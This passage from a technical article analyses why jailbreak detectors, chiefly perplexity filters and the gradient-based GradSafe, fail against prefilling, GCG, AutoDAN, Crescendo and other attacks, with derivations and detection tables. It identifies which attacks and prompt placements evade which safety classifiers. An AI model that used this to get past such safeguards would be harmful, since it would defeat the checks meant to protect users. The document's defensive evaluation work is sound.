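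The way the software assembled the text could also matter. If it appended the prefill to the user's message, the scoring model had to predict the opening of a reply in the middle of a user's turn. If it included the template's marker tokens in the score, they could have raised it, and the three models use different markers. This might explain the prefilling results, but again not the AutoDAN results, because AutoDAN doesn't change the structure of the conversation.

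A filter that scored text by its highest-scoring stretch instead of the average would explain the results for both attacks on Qwen and Llama, because longer texts contain more stretches that could cross the threshold. But on Mistral, the rate fell from 1.5% on direct requests, about 8 of 520, to 0% with the prefill. Adding text at the end cannot lower a maximum taken over a sliding window. It can lower the maximum over separate chunks, which Jain and colleagues used, because the prefill fills up the request's last incomplete chunk. The filter may therefore have used separate chunks, but that would not explain why so many attacks crossed the threshold on two models and none did on the third.

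Hu and colleagues tested none of these explanations. Listing the negative log-probability of each token in a few flagged texts would do much to settle the question, because it would show whether the high perplexity came from the first word of the prefill, the template's markers or somewhere else.

### What the average hides

A prefilling attack does contain one statistical oddity, which is that the reply begins in a way the model itself would rarely choose. A filter could look for this directly by scoring only the prefill, with the request as context. In the notation used earlier, where $x$ is everything before the reply and $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_k$ is the prefill, this conditional perplexity is

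$$\mathrm{PPL}(\hat{y} \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln P(\hat{y}_i \mid x, \hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_{i-1})\right).$$

Suppose an aligned model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.02 as the first word after a harmful request and 0.45 after a harmless one. That makes the word 22.5 times less probable after the harmful request, a difference of 3.1 nats. Perplexity averages this difference over all the tokens scored. If the rest of the text is equally probable in both cases, the perplexity of an 8-token prefill is 1.48 times higher after the harmful request. Over the 20 tokens of request and prefill, it is only 1.17 times higher. Ordinary differences in wording can easily hide a difference this small, since changing "good" to "bad" in the sentence about the film multiplied its perplexity by 1.74.

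The gap also depends on which model computes the score. GPT-2 has no refusal training, so there is no particular reason to expect it to assign "Sure" a lower probability after a harmful request than after a harmless one. A filter that uses GPT-2, such as NVIDIA's, would miss this signal even if it scored the first token of the reply separately. To detect it, the filter needs a scoring model that would normally refuse harmful requests.

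Conditional perplexity is already used elsewhere in security. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) applies it to computer logs, using a language model to score each new entry given past entries and flag those that are hard to predict. For jailbreaks, *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) suggests that defenders could score only the added suffix, and notes that none of the perplexity defences it cites tried this. Scoring a suffix separately requires first finding where the request ends and the attack begins, whereas the boundary of a prefill is already available to the operator's software.

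*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) introduced SPD, a related detector that uses the model's next-token scores to predict, from a single run, whether the output will be harmful. It also worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose interfaces reveal only part of those scores. SPD uses information that a plain perplexity filter averages away, but it does not measure how improbable a given prefill is.

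The main objection to flagging improbable prefills is that legitimate ones are improbable too. Programmers write the start of a reply because the model would otherwise start differently. A chat model might open with the curly bracket of a JSON object only once in a thousand replies, a surprisal of 6.9 nats, while "Sure" after a harmful request has a surprisal of only 3.9 nats in the example above. A threshold low enough to catch the attack would therefore also flag the JSON prefill. An operator could exempt the prefills that its customers normally use, but it could then flag anything not on that list without using a language model.

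Comparing the prefill's probability after the actual request with its probability after a harmless one might work better, but it would mostly measure how likely the model is to refuse. The comparison is meant to flag "Sure" after a harmful request without flagging a curly bracket, which is improbable after either request. But when the model is about to refuse, almost all of the probability goes to refusals, so every other opening becomes less likely, including the bracket. An operator could more simply run the model on the request without the prefill and check whether it is likely to refuse. This check would be only as reliable as the model's own refusals, and Mistral failed to refuse about a third of the direct requests.

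## How GradSafe scores a prompt and what a prefill does to the score

GradSafe also relies on the model's tendency to refuse, but measures it without generating a reply. It appends "Sure" to a prompt, as if the model had started to agree, and calculates how training would change the model's weights to make that word more likely. Xie and colleagues found that in some parts of the network, these changes are similar across harmful prompts but different for harmless ones. They suggest this is because training a model to agree to harmful requests disrupts its safety alignment, which would involve the same weights whatever the request is about.

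### Building the reference gradient

GradSafe needs some preparation for each model. Xie and colleagues used four reference prompts. The two unsafe ones ask for fake news about China and, inside a jailbreak template, for a pornographic story. The two safe ones ask for a cake recipe and a story about pets. The software inserts each prompt into GradSafe's fixed sentence, appends "Sure" and computes the loss, which is the surprisal of that word:

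$$L = -\ln P(\text{Sure} \mid x).$$

Backpropagation then computes the gradient of the loss, which contains one number for every weight in the model. Each number is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so training on two prompts with similar gradients would change the model in similar ways.

To compare gradients, GradSafe uses cosine similarity:

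$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and -1 if they point in opposite directions. The lengths of the vectors do not affect it.

GradSafe splits the gradient of each weight matrix into rows and columns and compares these instead of whole gradients. For Llama 2 7B, this gives 1,359,872 rows and 1,138,688 columns, which exactly matches the attention and feed-forward matrices in the model's 32 layers. The count therefore leaves out the output matrix, which turns the last hidden state into a score for each word in the vocabulary.

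For each slice, the reference gradient is the average of the gradients of the two unsafe prompts. GradSafe computes the cosine between this reference and each of the four prompts, then subtracts the average for the safe prompts from the average for the unsafe ones. It keeps the slices where this gap is larger than 1. Xie and colleagues illustrate the selection with three slices:

| | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 |
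|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine of the unsafe prompts | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Average cosine of the safe prompts | 0.30 | 0.45 | -0.25 |
| Gap | -0.10 | 0 | 1.10 |

Only slice 3 passes. In Llama 2 7B, 11.78% of the rows and 3.53% of the columns pass, for a total of about 200,000 slices, or 8% of all slices. Xie and colleagues call the weights in these slices safety-critical parameters.

A cosine can't be higher than 1, so a gap above 1 means the safe prompts have a negative average cosine. On every selected slice, then, training the model to answer the safe prompts with "Sure" would on average push the weights partly against the direction for the unsafe prompts.

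A lower cutoff would include slices with no real pattern. Even two orthogonal gradients of equal length each have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with their average. If the safe gradients were orthogonal to that average, the gap would be 0.71. This may be why 56.47% of the rows and 72.57% of the columns have a gap above 0.5.

### Scoring a new prompt

To score a new prompt, GradSafe again appends "Sure" and computes the gradient. It then compares each selected slice with the stored reference for that slice and averages the cosines. If $C$ is the set of selected slices, $g_c(x)$ the new gradient on slice $c$ and $r_c$ the reference gradient, the score is

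$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \cos\big(g_c(x),\, r_c\big).$$

Xie and colleagues flag a prompt if its score is above 0.25. Computing the score takes one forward and one backward pass, and the model doesn't generate any text.

GradSafe's developers tested it with Llama 2 7B on XSTest and on half of ToxicChat, a set of 10,166 prompts from real users. Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe, and the AUPRC averages it over all detection rates. A random detector's AUPRC is roughly the share of unsafe prompts in the data, which is 0.44 for XSTest and 0.07 for ToxicChat. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding*, by Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, reports 366 unsafe prompts among the 5,083 in ToxicChat's test half.

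| Detector | AUPRC on ToxicChat | AUPRC on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.487 | 0.713 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.604 | 0.779 |
| Llama Guard | 0.635 | 0.889 |
| GradSafe | 0.755 | 0.936 |

The first two are online moderation services. Llama Guard is Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on about 10,000 prompts and responses to classify them as safe or unsafe, so GradSafe did better than a trained classifier built on the same model. These results are from 2024 and are weak evidence of how GradSafe compares with newer classifiers. Even in these results, GradSafe missed a third of the unsafe ToxicChat prompts at its threshold of 0.25, and a quarter of the prompts it flagged were safe.

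Xie and colleagues also described a version that trains a logistic regression on the cosines instead of averaging them, which raised the AUPRC on ToxicChat to 0.816. An operator could in principle train this version on prefilled requests so that it relied on slices that still work with a prefill, but nobody seems to have tried.

None of these tests included a prefilled reply, because both datasets consist of user prompts.

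### What the signal depends on

GradSafe needs a model with safety training. When Xie and colleagues replaced the chat version of Llama 2 with the pretrained version, which has no such training, the AUPRC on XSTest fell from 0.936 to 0.574. Evidently, a harmful topic produces the gradient pattern only if the model has learned to respond to that topic with something other than agreement.

Slice selection matters too. Using one cosine for the entire gradient lowered the AUPRC on ToxicChat from 0.755 to 0.633. The choice of unsafe reference prompts had a smaller effect. With two unsafe prompts drawn at random from a pool of ten, the AUPRC on XSTest averaged 0.911 (standard deviation 0.042), and with all ten it was 0.932. Changing the safe prompts made almost no difference.

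Xie and colleagues also replaced "Sure" with other replies. "I'm sorry" gave an AUPRC of 0.914 on XSTest, nearly as high as "Sure", but "I" alone gave 0.687. They conclude that only a clear agreement or a clear refusal activates the safety-critical parameters.

This result seems to conflict with Hu and colleagues' suggestion that GradSafe fails because a prefill makes "Sure" a natural next word and so suppresses the gradient. "I'm sorry" is presumably a natural reply to a harmful request on Llama 2, yet GradSafe still worked with it. However, the reference prompts in that test also used "I'm sorry" as the reply, so GradSafe compared natural replies with natural replies. With a prefill, it would compare a natural "Sure" with a reference in which "Sure" was unnatural. The ablation shows that a likely reply can still produce a useful signal, but not that the signal would match the usual reference.

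### Why a smaller gradient is not enough

The explanation is that making "Sure" more likely shrinks the gradient, and that a smaller gradient lowers GradSafe's score. The first part is true, but the second doesn't follow, because cosine similarity ignores the gradient's length. A short derivation, which isn't in either paper but uses only standard calculus, makes this exact.

Let $p_j$ be the model's probability for word $j$ at the position where GradSafe puts "Sure". The model gets these probabilities by applying the softmax function to its output scores $z_j$. The gradient of the loss with respect to these scores is

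$$e_j = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j - y_j,$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for "Sure" and 0 for every other word. A training step would therefore raise the score of "Sure" and lower the score of each competing word in proportion to that word's probability.

Now write $p_S$ for the probability of "Sure", and $q_j = p_j / (1 - p_S)$ for each competing word's share of the remaining probability. The gradient splits into a size and a direction:

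$$e = (1 - p_S)\,u, \qquad u_S = -1, \quad u_j = q_j \text{ for every other word}.$$

The probability of "Sure" appears only in the factor $1 - p_S$. Backpropagation is linear in $e$, so this factor multiplies the gradient of every weight and cancels out of every cosine similarity. If a prefill raised the probability of "Sure" from 0.02 to 0.90 and changed nothing else, the gradient would shrink almost tenfold, but GradSafe's score would stay the same.

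Gradients close to zero are a minor exception. Rounding errors can distort their direction. To avoid dividing by zero, common implementations of cosine similarity also set a minimum value for the denominator, which would pull the cosine towards zero. Nobody has reported whether gradients in GradSafe get small enough for this to matter.

A prefill can also change which words compete with "Sure", the hidden states from which the model makes its prediction, and the number of tokens that contribute to the gradient.

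### An example with four words

The effect of the competing words is easiest to see in the output matrix. GradSafe doesn't score this matrix, but the gradients of the inner layers all start from the same error vector $e$. If $h$ is the last hidden state and $W$ the output matrix, then $z = Wh$, and the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is the outer product $e h^\top$. Each entry is one element of $e$ multiplied by one element of $h$. For two inputs, the cosine of these matrices splits into two factors:

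$$\cos\!\big(e h^\top,\, e' h'^\top\big) = \cos(e, e') \cdot \cos(h, h').$$

Suppose the vocabulary has only four entries: "Sure", a word that opens a refusal, a content word that continues an answer, and everything else. The probabilities below are invented. The last two columns give the length of the error vector and its cosine with the reference.

| Input | Sure | Refusal opener | Content word | Other | Length | Cosine |
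|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reference | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.35 | 1.00 |
| Another direct request | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| Harmless request | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Prefill, content word expected | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 1.33 | 0.56 |
| Prefill, "Sure" expected | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.80 |

A threshold of 0.7 would flag the direct request and pass the harmless one. It would also flag the prefill that makes "Sure" likely, even though its gradient is less than a tenth as long as the reference gradient. It would miss the prefill that makes a content word likely to come next. There, "Sure" is as improbable as in the reference and the gradient is about as long, but the likely alternative to "Sure" is no longer a refusal.

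The cosine depends on how the model divides the rest of the probability. If "Sure" stays at 0.90, the cosine rises to 1.00 when the refusal opener gets the remaining 0.10 and drops to 0.53 when the content word gets it. A prefill that makes "Sure" natural could therefore be easy or hard to detect.

The second factor, the cosine of the hidden states, would probably lower the similarity further, because the model's hidden state when it is about to continue a sentence likely differs from its hidden state when it is about to begin a refusal.

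The example can't reproduce the size of GradSafe's drop. The cosine between two error vectors for the same target word is never below 0.5, because both vectors are negative for that word and zero or positive for all the others. GradSafe's threshold is 0.25, and the safe reference prompts have negative cosines on average on the selected slices. Scores that low must come from changes to the error as it propagates back through the network.

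### Inner layers add up every position

In the inner layers, the model applies each weight matrix at every token position, and the gradient is a sum over positions:

$$G = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i\, a_i^\top.$$

Here $a_i$ is the input to the matrix at position $i$, and $\delta_i$ is the backpropagated error at the matrix's output at that position. A prefill adds terms to this sum. If these terms are unrelated to the reference gradient, they dilute the signal from the request.

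For example, suppose that a direct request has a cosine of 0.5 with the reference on some slice. A prefill adds a component of the same length, at right angles to both the request's gradient and the reference. The cosine falls to 0.35. If the new component is twice as long, the cosine falls to 0.22, which is below GradSafe's threshold. (These numbers are also invented.)

The prefill also affects the terms for the request itself. The inputs $a_i$ at those positions stay the same because they depend only on earlier tokens. But the errors $\delta_i$ propagate back from the position where GradSafe places "Sure", and the prefill changes both the prediction there and the path back to the request. A prefill can therefore change the gradients computed from the user's message even though it leaves the hidden states there unchanged.

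Dilution alone doesn't fit the results well. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) use dilution to explain why GradSafe became less accurate on Llama 3.1 8B when they scored more conversation turns together, but they found no such decline on Qwen2.5-7B. Hu and colleagues used the same two models, and Qwen was the one on which GradSafe missed every prefilled request. Their prefills were also probably much shorter than several turns of conversation.

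### When a more natural "Sure" would lower the score

The factor $1 - p_S$ cancels only if "Sure" is the only token in the loss. In their implementation, Sheta and colleagues compute the loss over a separator marker followed by "Sure", and they use the same suffix for the reference gradient. They say they reuse GradSafe's scoring rule unchanged, so other implementations may well compute the loss this way too.

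With two target tokens, the gradient is the sum of one part for the marker and one for "Sure". If "Sure" becomes more likely, its part shrinks while the marker's part does not, so the direction of the sum moves towards the marker's part.

Suppose that on some slice the two parts are equally long and at right angles. Suppose also that the "Sure" part points the same way for all harmful requests, while the marker part varies between prompts and is unrelated to anything in the reference. A direct request then has a cosine of 0.5 with the reference. If a prefill shrinks the "Sure" part to a tenth of its length, the cosine falls to 0.07. Under these assumptions, Hu and colleagues' explanation would be right, and the signal could almost disappear.

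The prefill must still make "Sure" likely at the position where GradSafe scores it. Whether it does depends on where the software puts the prefill.

### Where the prefill stands

Someone who runs GradSafe on a prefilled request can assemble the text in several ways. The competing words in this table are what one would expect from an aligned model, not measurements:

| Text that GradSafe scores | Main competitors of the scored reply | Likely effect on the score |
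|---|---|---|
| Request, then "Sure" as the reply, with the prefill removed | Refusals | None |
| Request and prefill in the user's turn, then "Sure" as the reply | Mostly refusals | Some dilution |
| Request in the user's turn, then the prefill and "Sure" in the reply | Content words | Large drop |
| Request in the user's turn, then the prefill itself in place of "Sure" | Refusals at the first word, few afterwards | Probably small |

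If the prefill is at the end of the user's message, the model still has to choose how to begin its reply, and it may well refuse. *Prefill-level Jailbreak* (2025) reports that requesting a certain opening in the user's turn was almost entirely ineffective as an attack, unlike placing text in the reply. Refusals would therefore remain the main alternatives to "Sure", so GradSafe should keep much of its signal unless the extra text dilutes it.

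If the prefill comes after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model has already begun to comply. After an opening such as "Sure, here is", the next word is normally part of the answer, so the prefill makes a second "Sure", the one GradSafe scores, less natural, contrary to what Hu and colleagues assume. GradSafe could still fail, because the likely alternatives to "Sure" are now content words rather than refusals. This arrangement also separates the marker from "Sure", so in an implementation like Sheta and colleagues', the scored text would no longer match the suffix used to compute the reference gradient.

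The last arrangement treats the prefill as the compliant reply and computes the loss on its tokens. If the prefill begins with "Sure", the gradient for that word is the same as for the direct request, because the model predicts it from the request alone. The later words of a fluent prefill are easy to predict, so they tend to add only small gradients. Over a very long prefill, these could still add up to a lot of noise, but computing the loss on the first word alone would avoid this. For a prefill that begins with "Sure", the result would then be the same as if the operator had removed the prefill.

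Hu and colleagues' near-zero detection rates fit the third arrangement best. That arrangement would also help explain why, in their results on Llama, GradSafe flagged far more GCG attacks than prefilled requests. A GCG suffix is in the user's turn, and Llama refused 88.3% of the GCG attacks by itself, so refusals must usually have remained the main alternatives to "Sure". This reasoning doesn't work for Qwen, which refused 71.2% of the GCG attacks even though GradSafe flagged only 17.7% of them. Something else, perhaps the gibberish in the suffix, must have changed the gradients there.

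### Revised versions of GradSafe

Two later detectors change how GradSafe compares gradients, but their papers don't include tests on prefilled requests either. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models*, argue that GradSafe relies too much on the signs of the gradients. Their detector, GradCoo, takes absolute values and rescales the gradients within each component of the model. It then measures how much a prompt resembles the unsafe reference relative to the safe one. Its AUPRC on XSTest was 0.955, compared with 0.936 for GradSafe.

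The evidence that signs are the problem is weaker than this improvement makes it seem. GradCoo's AUPRC dropped to 0.575 without the absolute values, but GradSafe keeps the signs and scores far higher. GradCoo's score is a ratio of similarities, which can vary erratically when some of them are negative, so the drop probably has more to do with GradCoo's formula than with GradSafe.

GradCoo's tests of different compliant replies are more useful for understanding prefills. Six replies, from "Yes" to an eight-word sentence of agreement, gave AUPRCs between 0.940 and 0.960. Detection hardly suffered with the longer replies, even though most of their words follow naturally from the ones before. This supports scoring the prefill itself as the reply. But these replies all came directly after the prompt, where the model could still have started a refusal instead.

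Chiniya and colleagues' detector computes one score with "Sure" as the target word and another with "Sorry", and flags a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. They consider GradSafe's single threshold brittle because small changes in calibration can cause large changes in false alarms. On XSTest, their method cut false alarms from 7.11% to 3.33% of all prompts, but the detection rate fell from 95% to 91%. On ToxicChat, it raised both false alarms and the detection rate.

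The rule requires both words, so the second can't help catch an attack that scores too low on the first. The second word would also have the same problem, because "Sorry" is as out of place as "Sure" in the middle of a sentence, and both would compete with content words. Chiniya and colleagues report that the original GradSafe flagged 99.23% of the plain AdvBench requests, which agrees with Hu and colleagues' high rates for direct requests.

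### Measurements that would decide

The quickest way to test Hu and colleagues' explanation would be to measure the gradient's length. If the prefill makes "Sure" likely, the gradient should be much shorter than for the direct request. If content words have replaced refusals as the likely continuation, the gradient could be about as long as before, as in the example, where the lengths were 1.33 and 1.35. The probability of "Sure" at the scored position would be even simpler to report because it needs no backpropagation.

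The cosine on each slice would help distinguish dilution from a change in the competing words. Unrelated text should pull the cosines towards zero. If the prefill instead made the model's state resemble its state after a harmless request, many cosines should turn negative, as they did for the safe reference prompts. The last layer's feed-forward matrices are especially informative because, if "Sure" is the only target token, their gradient comes entirely from the position that predicts it. Adding positions can't dilute that gradient, so a large drop in these slices' cosines would have to come from a change in the prediction or in the hidden state that produces it.

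Finally, one could remove the prefill and score the same request again with the same template and threshold. Hu and colleagues report high detection rates for direct requests, which suggests the score would recover, but they don't say whether the two tests were otherwise identical. If the score recovered for each request, the prefill would be the cause of the drop; if not, some other difference, such as the template, would be. Moving the prefill from the reply to the end of the user's message would then show how much of the drop depends on its placement. Each variant needs only one backward pass per request.

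## Gradient detectors on other attacks, conversations and models

GradSafe also misses many attacks that leave the start of the reply alone. Hu and colleagues ran it on GCG and AutoDAN with the same thresholds as before, which 10% of the safe XSTest prompts exceeded. The results depended heavily on the model:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe, GCG attacks flagged | 17.7% | 36.7% | 76.4% |
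| GradSafe, AutoDAN attacks flagged | 10.0% | 2.0% | 76.0% |
| Model's own refusals, GCG | 71.2% | 44.6% | 88.3% |
| Model's own refusals, AutoDAN | 55.6% | 3.2% | 54.4% |

On Qwen, GradSafe flagged 25 of the 250 AutoDAN attacks, as many as random scores would. On Mistral, it flagged only 5. On Llama, it caught about three quarters of both other attacks but only 12.0% of the prefilled requests. Prefilling is therefore one of several attacks that defeat GradSafe on Qwen and Mistral, but the only one of the three that does so on Llama.

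Refusal rates only partly account for why GradSafe's detection rate differs between models. GradSafe should keep much of its signal when refusals are the main alternatives to "Sure". Mistral fits this, because it almost never refused an AutoDAN attack and GradSafe almost never flagged one. But Qwen and Llama refused nearly the same share of AutoDAN attacks, and GradSafe flagged 10% on Qwen and 76% on Llama. The long text AutoDAN adds around a request may dilute the gradient more on Qwen, but Hu and colleagues report no measurements that would show this.

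### Attacks spread over a conversation

Sheta and colleagues tested GradSafe on attacks in which the user works towards a harmful goal over several turns. Their program discards the assistant's replies, runs GradSafe on every fixed-size window of consecutive user turns, and uses the highest score for the whole conversation. They also tried scoring all the user turns as one text. None of these versions reads the assistant's turns, so a prefill could not have affected their scores. The study instead shows how well GradSafe's signal remains reliable when the user's messages change.

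The attacks were 537 conversations written by people trying to jailbreak a model. Sheta and colleagues compared them with two sets of harmless conversations. One contained 183 synthetic conversations about subjects such as cooking and travel, which they generated with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other contained 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs, with about the same distribution of lengths as the attacks.

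With Llama 3.1 8B and three-turn windows, the AUROC was 0.98 against the synthetic conversations and 0.76 against the real ones. The attacks were the same in both tests, so the whole difference comes from the harmless conversations. The threshold that worked best on the synthetic data was about 0.02, compared with 0.25 in the original GradSafe, and it flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations and 90.9% of the real ones. Polite questions about cooking evidently score so low that a threshold chosen using them flags almost any real conversation.

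An operator can fix the false alarms by choosing a new threshold, but this doesn't improve the ranking. At a 10% false positive rate on WildChat, GradSafe caught 40% of the attacks with three-turn windows and 51% with single turns. Hu and colleagues reported that it caught every direct request on the same Llama model at a 10% false positive rate on XSTest.

WildChat serves as the sample of harmless conversations, but Sheta and colleagues checked some of it by hand and found jailbreak templates and role-play that tested the model's safety rules. They kept these because real traffic contains them. Some of the false alarms may therefore be correct detections, and the true AUROC may be somewhat higher.

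These are the AUROCs against WildChat for different amounts of text:

| User turns scored together | Human-written attacks, Llama | Successful Crescendo attacks, Llama | Human-written attacks, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.810 | 0.502 | 0.561 |
| Two | 0.787 | 0.365 | 0.564 |
| Three | 0.761 | 0.305 | 0.573 |
| Seven | 0.736 | 0.301 | 0.555 |
| All | 0.738 | 0.316 | 0.591 |

On Llama, adding context made detection of the human-written attacks worse. The effect was largest in long conversations, which is consistent with dilution. In conversations with seven or more user turns, the AUROC was 0.86 for single turns and 0.74 for the whole history.

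### Attacks that score lower than ordinary conversations

The Crescendo attack starts with an innocent question and escalates gradually, often building on the model's replies. Sheta and colleagues automated it with a 70-billion-parameter model as the attacker and Llama 3.1 8B as the target. The attack succeeded on 149 of 200 harmful goals from HarmBench, and the successful attacks averaged about three user turns.

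When GradSafe scored single turns, it could not distinguish these attacks from WildChat conversations (AUROC 0.50). With three-turn windows, the AUROC fell to 0.31, meaning that GradSafe scored the harmless conversation higher than the attack in about seven out of ten pairs. The 95% confidence interval for this result, 0.26 to 0.35, excludes the 0.50 expected from random scoring.

Conversation length might explain part of this. The WildChat sample matched the length of the human-written attacks, not of the Crescendo attacks, and a longer conversation has more windows that could produce a high maximum score. But the AUROC was still only 0.32 when GradSafe scored each conversation once, as a single text, so the number of windows can't be the main reason.

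Sheta and colleagues read some of the successful attacks and found that the user rarely stated the final harmful request. The user's messages were neutral and formal, framed as questions about history, fiction or policy, and the harmful content appeared only in the model's replies. Real users sometimes write emotional or provocative messages, which may produce a stronger safety gradient than a polished Crescendo prompt.

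The result resembles GradSafe's failure on prefilled requests, where it also scored below chance on Qwen and Mistral. However, the Crescendo figure describes the whole ranking, while the prefilling figures describe a single threshold. The causes also seem to differ. In a prefilling attack, the user's message states the harmful request openly, so an operator can remove the prefill and score what remains. A successful Crescendo attack contains no such message, so a detector would probably have to read the model's replies to catch it.

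Llama Guard 3, a newer version of the trained safety classifier, also failed when Sheta and colleagues gave it the same user turns. Its AUROC on successful Crescendo attacks was between 0.14 and 0.19. They point out that Llama Guard was designed to judge replies as well as prompts, and that they had withheld the replies.

They also tried three repairs to GradSafe, all with three-turn windows on human-written attacks:

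- They subtracted or divided out a baseline for the surrounding context. Three versions of this had AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.72, compared with 0.76 for plain GradSafe.
- They estimated which gradient directions were typical of harmless conversations and removed them. The AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.70 in a pilot with 120 attacks and 120 harmless conversations.
- They built the reference gradient from conversations instead of single prompts. The AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.75 in a pilot with 20 of each.

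The last pilot is too small to show that the new reference made detection worse, since the standard error of an AUROC with 20 examples per class is about 0.07. The subtraction result is more informative because it uses the full data. It suggests that the context and the harmful request affect overlapping parts of the gradient, so removing the effect of one also removes some of the effect of the other.

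### Why GradSafe looks both strong and useless on Qwen

Hu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.942 for GradSafe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Sheta and colleagues got between 0.55 and 0.59 on the same model. The results are compatible because AUROC measures how well a detector separates two particular sets of inputs, and the studies shared neither set. Hu and colleagues compared short unsafe questions with short safe ones, while Sheta and colleagues compared jailbreak conversations with real chatbot logs.

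Their data on Llama allow a rough estimate of how much the harmless set matters. Of the 200 Crescendo runs, 51 crashed before finishing. In a secondary analysis, Sheta and colleagues replaced each of these with the original HarmBench request, as a single plain message. This raised the AUROC for single turns from 0.5018 to 0.5856. An AUROC is an average over attacks, so one can work out the value for the 51 plain requests alone:

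$$\frac{200 \times 0.5856 - 149 \times 0.5018}{51} \approx 0.83.$$

Plain harmful requests therefore had an AUROC of about 0.83 against WildChat, whereas Hu and colleagues found 0.984 on XSTest with the same Llama model. The human-written jailbreaks had almost the same AUROC, 0.81. On Llama, most of the drop seems to come from the harmless conversations rather than the attacks. Part of the drop comes from taking the maximum over turns, because a long harmless conversation has more chances to score high than a single plain request.

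GradSafe's performance fell much more on Qwen than on Llama, so harmless data can't be the whole explanation unless it affects Qwen far more strongly. The type of attack is probably another cause. On Qwen, GradSafe caught 99.4% of direct requests but few GCG or AutoDAN attacks, while on Llama it caught most of both. Qwen's reference gradient may match little besides plainly worded requests, and people trying to jailbreak a model over several turns often avoid plain wording.

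The problem doesn't affect every use of gradients on Qwen models. Chiniya and colleagues ran their two-word version of GradSafe on the newer Qwen3-4B, and it flagged 88.5% of the unsafe XSTest prompts and 10% of the 250 safe ones. These prompts were again short and plainly worded.

The two studies may also have implemented GradSafe differently. Sheta and colleagues built a reference gradient and selected its slices specifically for Qwen, and they caution that their result reflects only one reference. Scoring plain AdvBench requests against WildChat on Qwen with both implementations would help separate these explanations. Whatever the explanation, operators should not reuse one model's threshold on another. The 0.02 threshold from Llama flagged 39% to 83% of the harmless conversations on Qwen, depending on the window.

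### The same detector on ten attacks

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, by Xin, Chen and colleagues, always computes GradSafe's gradients on Llama 2 with the original threshold of 0.25, whichever model the attacker is targeting. Differences between its results therefore come from the attack prompts. Without any attack, GradSafe flagged 97% of harmful requests and 12% of harmless requests on matching topics.

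The paper describes its evaluation as covering eight attack types, but its tables list ten attacks. The ranges below are for prompts aimed at five open-weight models, except for Crescendo, which Xin and colleagues ran against two versions of GPT-4.

| Attack | What it does to the request | Flagged by GradSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Escalates over several turns | 97% |
| AdvPrompter | Adds a readable suffix | 91–97% |
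| PAIR | Has another model rewrite it repeatedly | 75–91% |
| TAP | Does the same with several candidates at once | 73–89% |
| AutoDAN | Wraps it in evolved, fluent text | 8–82% |
| Adaptive attack | Adds a template and a searched suffix | 0–75% |
| ReNeLLM | Rewords it and sets it inside another task | 1–98% |
| DrAttack | Splits it into fragments | 8–26% |
| DeepInception | Places it in nested fictional scenes | 15–23% |
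| CodeChameleon | Encrypts it inside a coding task | 0% |

Some of these numbers are unreliable. For ReNeLLM prompts aimed at Mistral, GradSafe's detection rate is 75% in the paper's main table but 3% in a figure. Even so, GradSafe clearly tends to do well when the harmful request remains readable and badly when the attack breaks it up or hides it. It caught none of the CodeChameleon attacks, which is unsurprising because they never state the request in readable form.

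The adaptive attack offers a rough check on Hu and colleagues' explanation for GradSafe's failures. It searches for a suffix that makes a chosen word, such as "Sure", as likely as possible on the target model. If a natural "Sure" suppresses GradSafe's signal, attacks tuned on Llama 2 should evade it best, because GradSafe uses Llama 2 to compute its gradients. GradSafe did flag only 23% of those attacks, compared with 59% to 75% of the attacks tuned on Vicuna, Qwen and Mistral. But it flagged none of the attacks tuned on Llama 3.1, even though they had not been optimised against Llama 2. Perhaps attackers have to disguise the prompt more when a model resists more strongly, which would fit the evidence at least as well as the explanation based on "Sure".

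GradSafe detected 97% of Crescendo attacks in Xin and colleagues' study but had an AUROC of 0.50 in Sheta and colleagues' study. Differences in the text and attacks tested may explain the gap. Xin and colleagues don't specify which turns GradSafe scored, but it detected plain harmful requests at the same rate, as one would expect if the scored text included the original request or a final turn that stated it openly. They also counted every attempted attack, although only 32% succeeded against GPT-4 Turbo and 43% against GPT-4o. Sheta and colleagues counted only successful attacks, which may have the most innocent wording. The 97% is therefore weak evidence that GradSafe can detect successful Crescendo attacks.

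### Gradient Cuff

Other detectors use gradients differently, so a prefill need not affect them in the same way. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, a different group from the one that developed SALO, proposed a detector that measures the size of a gradient instead of its direction. The gradient is of a quantity they call the refusal loss, the probability that the model does *not* refuse a prompt. To estimate it, the detector samples $N$ replies and looks for stock refusal phrases:

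$$f(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i,$$

where $Y_i$ is 1 if reply $i$ contains a refusal phrase and 0 otherwise. If $f(x)$ is below 0.5, meaning that the model refuses more often than not, the detector rejects the prompt immediately.

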